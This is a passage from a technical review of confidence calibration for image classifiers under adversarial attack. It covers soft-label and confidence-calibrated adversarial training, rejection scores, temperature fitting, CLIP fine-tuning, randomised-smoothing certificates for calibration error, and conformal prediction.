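Training with soft labels removes the late rise in calibration error, but it helps less if an engineer already uses early stopping. Under Square Attack, the soft-label network's ECE is almost three times that of the one-hot network. Underconfidence in the soft-label network would explain this. Square Attack usually leaves more of a robust network's predictions correct than PGD does. Higher accuracy widens the gap between confidence and accuracy if a network is underconfident, but narrows it if the network is overconfident, as seems to have happened with the best one-hot version. If this explanation is right, the soft-label network may be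 even worse calibrated on unaltered images, where its accuracy is 83%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their model is still not well calibrated.

Qin and colleagues' targets gave the best calibration on unattacked images. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 2.5% with one-hot labels, 1.1% with label smoothing and 0.6% with their method. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 16.7%, 10.1% and 6.4%. When they adapted one softening weight for all images instead of ten weights, one for each vulnerability group, the ECE on corrupted images was 9.6%, so the grouping accounts for most of the gain over label smoothing. These results don't show how the network behaves under PGD. Since the network never trains on attacked images, PGD would probably still flip most of its predictions.

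### Training a network to be unsure

Unlike the others, Stutz and colleagues use a uniform target to train the network to have low confidence on attacked images, so that the system can reject them rather than classify them correctly.

Ordinary adversarial training protects a network only against the perturbations it trained on, so an attacker can often succeed with a slightly larger perturbation budget or a different norm. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the one-hot labels, which train the network to be highly confident everywhere within the budget. A uniform prediction can sensibly extend to all the images beyond the budget, but high confidence in one class can't, because some of those images belong to other classes.

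To set the rejection threshold, they use unaltered held-out images and allow at most 1% of the correctly classified ones to be rejected. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, this gave a threshold of about 60%. They then measure the confidence-thresholded robust error. With $c$ for confidence, $F$ for the predicted class and $\theta$ for the threshold, it is

$$\text{RErr}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,\; c(x_n+\delta) \ge \theta} \mathbb{1}\left[F(x_n+\delta) \ne y_n\right]}{\sum_{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\left[c(x_n+\delta) \ge \theta\right]}$$

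The numerator is the number of images on which an attacker can cause an accepted error. The denominator is the number of images that the network accepts under at least one allowed perturbation. If there are 960 such images and the attacker can cause an accepted error on 240 of them, the error is 25%. A perturbation of zero is allowed, so every image that the network accepts unaltered stays in the denominator, even if the network rejects the attacked version. With a threshold of zero, the formula reduces to one minus robust accuracy.

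Rejections carry no penalty here, even if the rejected prediction was right. That suits a system whose fallback takes little effort. But a hospital that sends rejected scans to doctors would be easy to overload, because the training target is practically uniform once a perturbation reaches half the budget. Almost any attack on such a network would create extra work, so an attacker wouldn't need a special underconfidence attack.

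### Why the attack must maximise confidence

Ordinary PGD is a poor test of this defence. Suppose one perturbation of the cat photograph leads to 1% cat, 50% dog and 49% frog, and another to 20% cat, 75% dog and 5% frog. The former has the higher log loss (4.6 against 1.6), so PGD prefers it. But a system with a 60% threshold rejects it and accepts the latter. Stutz and colleagues therefore maximise the confidence in any wrong class:

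$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{k \ne y} \; f_k(x+\delta)$$

They also had to change the search, so their version of PGD takes a step only if it raises this objective and otherwise reduces the step size. It uses momentum, runs for up to 1,000 steps, and starts once from the unaltered image as well as from random points. They combined it with six other attacks and counted an image as an error if any run succeeded.

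On SVHN, the most successful single run against Stutz and colleagues' network caused a thresholded error of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together caused 39.1%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that their network is harder to attack. The wide gap between its two figures may also mean that the attacks were unreliable and that further runs would have found more errors.

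On CIFAR-10, they compared their method with adversarial training on half attacked and half unaltered images. All the figures are thresholded errors, and only the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 was used in training. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of all the changes to an image:

| Attack and budget | Adversarial training | Stutz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
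| $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $\ell_2$, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| $\ell_1$, 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% |

The method is slightly worse against the attack it trained on and seems far better against the other norms, but its reported $\ell_2$ error must be too low. A perturbation that changes each of an image's 3,072 colour values by at most 0.03 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most $0.03 \times \sqrt{3072} = 1.66$, so the $\ell_2$ budget of 2 includes every perturbation from the second row. An attacker with that budget can cause all the accepted errors counted in the 68.4%. Allowing for a somewhat larger denominator, the true $\ell_2$ error must be at least about 65%, so the $\ell_2$ attacks missed many errors. The same contradiction appears on SVHN, where the reported error is 39.1% for $\ell_\infty$ and 29.0% for $\ell_2$. The network may still resist $\ell_2$ attacks better than ordinary adversarial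 training does, but by much less than the difference in the table.

The method did better on inputs that resemble no class. When the attack started from random noise instead of a photograph, the CIFAR-10 network trained with the method accepted none of the resulting inputs, while the one trained with ordinary adversarial training accepted 75%.

### Later tests, and a second score for rejection

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, retested the method on CIFAR-10. They set thresholds that reject at most 5% of correct predictions and measured the accuracy of the predictions that remained:

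| Attack at 8/255 | Stutz and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 86.1% |
| PGD-100 | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| Multi-target attack | 34.2% | 53.7% |

The multi-target attack, which aims at different wrong classes in turn, did by far the most damage to the confidence-based defence. Under PGD with a budget of 16/255, the order reversed, and the method of Stutz and colleagues reached 45.1% while TRADES reached 37.6%. Some of the claimed benefit beyond the training budget therefore appeared. If Pang and colleagues set their thresholds on the attacked images, the test puts a network designed to have low confidence in those images at a disadvantage.

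Despite its name, confidence-calibrated adversarial training does not necessarily produce a low ECE. Qin and colleagues trained networks with this method and measured an ECE of 2.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.5% and 6.1% after standard training.

Pang and colleagues propose a different basis for rejection. They define a network's "true confidence" as the probability it assigns to the true class. This equals the ordinary confidence when the prediction is right, but when the prediction is wrong, the two add up to at most 100%. So among predictions with more than 50% confidence, the true confidence is above 50% for every correct one and below 50% for every wrong one.

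Rejecting by true confidence would help enormously. On PGD-10 images, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 53.6% accurate. Rejecting by ordinary confidence raised this to 57.2%, and rejecting by true confidence to 88.8%. Of course, nobody can compute the true confidence without knowing the label. Pang and colleagues therefore add a small network that outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1, and train the product

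$$\text{R-Con}(x) = c(x) \cdot A(x)$$

to match the true confidence. They call the product the rectified confidence. The ideal $A(x)$ is 1 for a correct prediction, and for a wrong one it is the true class's probability divided by the confidence.

Suppose the small network's output $A(x)$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value. Pang and colleagues prove that, among predictions with confidence above $1/(2-\xi)$, the rectified confidence is then above 50% for every correct prediction and below 50% for every wrong one. With $\xi = 0.2$, the confidence must exceed 55.6%. The ideal value for a correct prediction is 1, so $A(x)$ is at least 0.9 and the rectified confidence exceeds $0.556 \times 0.9 = 0.5$. If the network instead gives a photograph of a cat 60% dog and 35% cat, the ideal value is $0.35/0.60 = 0.58$, so $A(x)$ is at most 0.68 and the rectified confidence is at most 41%.

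The proof relies on the small network's output being close to the ideal value, which would already reveal whether the prediction is right. The theorem doesn't guarantee such an output on an attacked image, and an operator can't check whether the condition holds because $\xi$ depends on the true label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applied to only about half of the attacked images in one of their tests.

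In practice, they reject by rectified confidence alone, and the gains are small. Accuracy after rejection rose from 57.3% to 58.2% for ordinary adversarial training under PGD-100, and from 53.7% to 54.8% for TRADES under the multi-target attack. Fooling both the classifier and the rejector took perturbations about 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone, but this ratio was nearly the same for an older rejection method.

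### Which data to fit a temperature on

Rejection thresholds are easier to choose if confidence is calibrated. Pang and colleagues point out that if a calibrated classifier accepts only predictions above a confidence threshold, the average accuracy of those predictions is at least equal to the threshold. This holds only for inputs like those on which the classifier is calibrated, so an engineer who fits a temperature has to decide which inputs to fit it on.

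The final one-hot network of Yu and colleagues shows how much can depend on this. It was about 82% accurate on unaltered images and 41% under PGD. Suppose it had 90% confidence in every prediction on unaltered images and 84% on attacked ones, with the remaining probability spread equally over the other nine classes. Minimising log loss then gives:

| Temperature fitted on | Temperature | Confidence, unaltered (82% accurate) | Confidence, attacked (41% accurate) |
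|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 90% | 84% |
| Unaltered images | 1.18 | 82% | 74% |
| Attacked images | 2.10 | 47% | 41% |

If a classifier is calibrated on either clean or adversarial images, its confidence on the other kind is off by more than 30 percentage points. Robust overfitting worsens this tradeoff because it widens the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy while keeping confidence high on both kinds of image.

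Robust overfitting also makes it essential to fit the temperature on held-out images. An overfitted network classifies nearly all attacked training images correctly, so the best temperature for those images would be below 1. Using that temperature would make the network more confident, although it is already far too confident on attacked test images.

Qin and colleagues measured a milder version of the mismatch on CIFAR-100. A temperature fitted on unaltered images lowered a standard network's ECE from 6.1% to 4.3% on unaltered images. On corrupted images, the same temperature lowered ECE from 18.2% to 14.0%, so most of the error remained. Their soft labels gave somewhat lower ECE, 2.3% on unaltered images and 13.2% on corrupted ones. Corruption is random, whereas an attacker searches for the worst case, so the mismatch under attack could be considerably larger.

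### Fine-tuning CLIP

Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. CLIP can classify images without training on those classes specifically. The user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP picks the one most similar to the image. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the text's vector, then divides the cosines by a temperature and applies a softmax.

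Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CLIP on CIFAR-10 with a budget of just 1/255. The model was often less uncertain about the attacked images than about the unaltered ones, and results were similar on other datasets. They consider this anomalous because uncertainty should increase as inputs get harder. It is less surprising given that the first attack in AutoAttack tends to produce confident errors.

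Their remedy also uses the absolute size of the similarities, which the softmax discards. If the cosines for cat, dog and frog are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, a temperature of 0.07 gives probabilities of 58%, 28% and 14%. Cosines of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 give the same probabilities, although the image matches every description less well. Lu and colleagues turn each cosine into an amount of evidence for its class,

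$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{\cos_k + 1}{0.07}\right),$$

and treat these amounts as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Each class's share of the total evidence is its usual softmax probability at that temperature. The total, $\alpha_0$, indicates how much the model has to go on, and for the two sets of cosines it differs by a factor of about four. They then fine-tune the model on attacked images. Earlier methods mostly pulled each attacked image towards the description of its true class, whereas theirs aligns the whole distribution, so it also preserves the similarities to other classes.

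Uncertainty due to lack of evidence is measured as $K/(\alpha_0 + K)$, which is about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $6 \times 10^{-8}$ for the two sets of cosines. The score can rank images, but both values are practically zero on its scale, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on 16 datasets with one label per image and on MS-COCO, where images have several. They report much better calibrated uncertainty, competitive robustness and preserved accuracy on unaltered images. They consider it a sign of success that the fine-tuned model is more uncertain than the original CLIP about unaltered images, in line with how hard the inputs are. But both models are given the same images, so the extra uncertainty can't reflect harder inputs. It improves calibration only if the original CLIP was overconfident on them.

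## Guaranteed bounds on calibration under attack

The expected calibration error (ECE) measured under one attack is a lower bound on the highest ECE an attacker could cause. An upper bound must hold for every perturbation within the budget.

Emde and colleagues build an upper bound on calibration error under attack from two guarantees for each prediction: the label does not change, and the confidence stays between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. Because the labels are fixed, a tester knows which predictions are correct under attack and can calculate the worst-case error from the intervals $[l, u]$.

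### Randomised smoothing

Ordinary networks have neither guarantee. Randomised smoothing, whose standard form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, turns any network into a classifier that has the first. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. A slightly altered image produces almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so the share of votes for each label can't change much, even if the network's own predictions are erratic.

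*Robust and Accurate* (2022) sets out the procedure. A first batch of noisy copies identifies the leading class. A second, larger batch gives a statistical lower bound $p$ on that class's share of the vote. If $p$ is above 50%, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the label, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Otherwise, the classifier abstains. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius $R$ is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under PGD is an upper bound.

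### An interval for the confidence

In randomized smoothing, a noisy copy that the network labels a cat with 51% confidence counts as much in the vote as one it labels a cat with 99% confidence. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found that certified radius and confidence were largely unrelated. Many ImageNet predictions had a large certified radius but low confidence.

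They therefore average the softmax outputs over the noisy copies. If $\bar{z}$ is the average confidence at the original image, then at any image within distance $R$ it lies between

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{z}) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{z}) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

The worst case is a network that gives the class 100% on one side of a flat boundary and 0% on the other, with the attacker moving straight towards or away from it. For an average confidence of 80% and a budget of 0.25, the interval depends heavily on the noise:

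| Noise level $\sigma$ | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 91% |
| 1 | 72% | 86% |

More noise narrows the interval but makes images harder to classify. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Emde and colleagues evaluated, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 78% to 84% with $\sigma = 0.12$ and 43% to 46% with $\sigma = 1$.

Kumar and colleagues tighten the interval by using the whole distribution of confidences instead of only the average. Suppose the network gives the top class exactly 55% on every noisy copy. The simple bound has to allow for a network that gives 100% on 55% of the copies and 0% on the rest, since the average is the same. A tester who knew the full distribution could rule this out and guarantee confidence above 50% at any radius. The actual gain is smaller because the tester has only a sample. With 100,000 copies,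 $\sigma = 0.25$ and their statistical settings, the guaranteed radius grows from about 0.03 to 0.29.

These intervals don't guarantee calibration, as Kumar and colleagues point out, because they take no account of whether the predictions are right.

### The certified Brier score

Emde and colleagues combine the intervals with the true labels. In the top-label Brier score, each prediction contributes its own squared gap between confidence and correctness, so the attacker can maximise the gaps one at a time. A correct prediction contributes most at its lowest possible confidence, and a wrong one at its highest:

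$$\text{certified Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{correct}} (1 - l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right]$$

Here are three predictions whose labels can't change:

| Prediction | Allowed confidence | Worst confidence | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Correct | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The certified score is $(0.16 + 0.25 + 0.49)/3 = 0.30$. If the attacker could also flip the first label and leave the confidence at 0.9, that prediction would contribute 0.81 instead of 0.16, so the bound requires the guarantee on labels.

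No confidences within the intervals give a higher score. The true worst case may be milder, because the intervals allow for the least favourable network that fits the sampled outputs. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.25 roughly doubled the score of lightly smoothed networks and raised the score of heavily smoothed ones by less than 50%.

Emde and colleagues take the label from the vote and the confidence from the average, which can favour different labels. If the classifier gives cat 51% and dog 49% on 60% of the noisy copies, and gives dog 99% on the rest, cat wins the vote but dog has the higher average, at 69%. The interval would then describe confidence in a label that the classifier didn't return.

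### Why the worst ECE is harder to find

The effect of one confidence on the ECE depends on which others share its bin. With the same three predictions and two bins divided at 0.5, the confidences that maximise the Brier score (0.6, 0.5 and 0.7) all fall into the upper bin. Their errors largely cancel, and the ECE is $|0.4 + 0.5 - 0.7|/3 = 0.07$. If the attacker instead lowers the third confidence to just under 0.5, that prediction moves to the lower bin, where nothing offsets its error, and the ECE rises to almost $(0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.47$. The attacker therefore does the most harm here by making the classifier less confident in its wrong prediction.

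Emde and colleagues call the highest ECE an attacker can cause on a given test set the certified calibration error. To search for it, they write the problem as a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem with both whole-number and continuous variables:

$$\max_{a,\,z}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\,\Bigl|\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{n,m}\,(c_n - z_{n,m})\Bigr|$$

The variable $a_{n,m}$ is 1 if prediction $n$ goes into bin $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $z_{n,m}$ is the confidence the prediction would have in that bin. The value $c_n$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Each prediction must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both the bin and the certified interval. With 2,000 predictions and 15 bins, there are up to $15^{2000}$ assignments.

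Their solver, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), starts with every prediction spread evenly over all the bins. It then alternates between raising the objective and penalising broken constraints until nearly every $a_{n,m}$ is 0 or 1. This takes under two minutes for 7,000 predictions. The intervals allow the resulting ECE, but it may not be the largest they allow. A guarantee needs the largest, so they call the result an approximate certified calibration error. ADMM usually found a higher ECE than gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the ECE, by up to 0.2. But in 2 of 19 comparisons, a single ADMM configuration found a lower value than the best of 2,000 gradient-ascent runs, so one run can miss the maximum.

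The certified Brier score also gives a strict limit on the ECE. The ECE can't exceed the mean gap between confidence and correctness, which in turn can't exceed the square root of the mean squared gap. In the three-prediction example, the limit is $\sqrt{0.30} = 0.55$. For smoothed CIFAR-10 networks that Emde and colleagues used as baselines, it compares with ADMM's answer as follows:

| Radius | ECE found by ADMM | Strict limit from the Brier score |
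|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.1% | 30.2% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 33.5% |
| 0.50 | 49.7% | 53.7% |
| 1.00 | 64.6% | 68.2% |

At radii of 0.20 and above, ADMM's answer can be at most about six points too low. At a radius of 0.05, the bound is too loose to check ADMM's answer.

With fixed bins, an exact answer also seems computable. The absolute value in each bin equals either the sum inside it or the negative of that sum. Once a program chooses a sign for every bin, it can pick the best bin and confidence for each prediction separately. Fifteen bins have only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ combinations of signs, so a computer can try them all and keep the largest result. This method fails for bins with equal numbers of predictions, because moving one prediction shifts the bin edges for others.

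### Adversarial calibration training

Emde and colleagues also use calibration attacks for training. They fine-tune smoothed, adversarially trained networks for ten passes through the data. For each batch, they search for perturbations that worsen calibration, then train the network to minimise log loss on the perturbed images. One version of the attack maximises the Brier score. The other maximises the ECE with ADMM and uses batches of 2,048 images instead of 256, because ECE is defined over a set of predictions.

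The table gives the lowest approximate certified calibration error on CIFAR-10 for each kind of training, among networks within three points of the highest certified accuracy:

| Training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.9% | 27.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| The same, with extra fine-tuning | 10.0% | 27.2% | 42.7% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning on Brier attacks | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.3% | 52.1% |
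| Fine-tuning on ECE attacks | 10.1% | 27.2% | 42.2% | 47.1% |

Compared with the original networks, the new training lowers the error by up to 8.0 points at a radius of 0.50 and 9.3 points at 1.00. But ordinary adversarial training for the same number of extra passes lowers it by 6.6 and 4.7 points, respectively. Only training with the ECE attack at a radius of 1.00 is clearly better than ordinary adversarial training. Selection also makes all the fine-tuned results look better, because each is the best of many training settings.

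Results at a radius of 1.00 were similar on two other datasets. The ECE attack lowered the error from 60.2% to 49.7% on SVHN and from 60.5% to 53.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the gains were only one or two points. Even the best CIFAR-10 result leaves a possible calibration error of 47%, with a certified accuracy of 35% to 38%.

Certified accuracy and certified calibration improve together at small radii but trade off at large ones. Emde and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the top two classes makes labels easier to certify but can also make the network overconfident.

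### Sets of labels instead of a confidence

Split conformal prediction instead guarantees how often a set of labels contains the true one. The engineer scores each held-out image by one minus the probability the classifier gives its true class, then finds the threshold that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. For a new image, the classifier returns every label whose score is within the threshold. On average, at least 90% of these sets contain the true label, provided that new and held-out images come from the same source. An attack breaks that condition. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, restore it by attacking the held-out images too. If both attacks are equally strong, the 90% guarantee applies again, and coverage stays between 88% and 92% for a range of similar test attack strengths. Adversarial training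 made the sets smaller. Their experiments use only the single-step FGSM attack, and their theory relies on approximations for small perturbations, so neither covers the worst case. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) covers the worst case by using certified bounds on the scores to build larger sets. Neither method calibrates the confidence in any single label, and high coverage is possible even with uninformative sets that list every class.

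### Budgets, cost and uncertified predictions

The smoothing guarantees above are for $\ell_2$ perturbations, while most of the PGD results in earlier sections use $\ell_\infty$. On a CIFAR image, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74. The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 tables, 1.00, covers only an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 4.6/255. On larger images, the same radius covers an even smaller $\ell_\infty$ budget, because a given $\ell_\infty$ budget allows a longer $\ell_2$ perturbation.

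The guarantees also apply only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many network evaluations for each image. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image in their main experiments and tested only 500 ImageNet images. Smoothing took about 3,200 of the project's roughly 5,000 GPU hours. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of failing, so 10,000 images would produce up to ten false label certificates on average.

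*CalCErt* (2026) bounds the calibration error in each bin for existing medical image classifiers, without retraining them. It estimates how fast a classifier's confidence can change near each image. The bound may not hold if an attacker finds a direction in which confidence changes faster than estimated.

The certified scores exclude every prediction whose label might change within the budget. Suppose 60% of predictions have certified labels and a worst-case ECE of 0.40. The attacker might make all the other predictions wrong with almost 100% confidence, so without further information the bound for the whole test set is $0.6 \times 0.40 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.64$. The excluded predictions also change with the radius, so two points on a published curve are computed on different sets of images. When Emde and colleagues kept only the CIFAR-10 images they could certify at every radius shown, the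 certified Brier score was much lower and hardly rose at small and medium radii.
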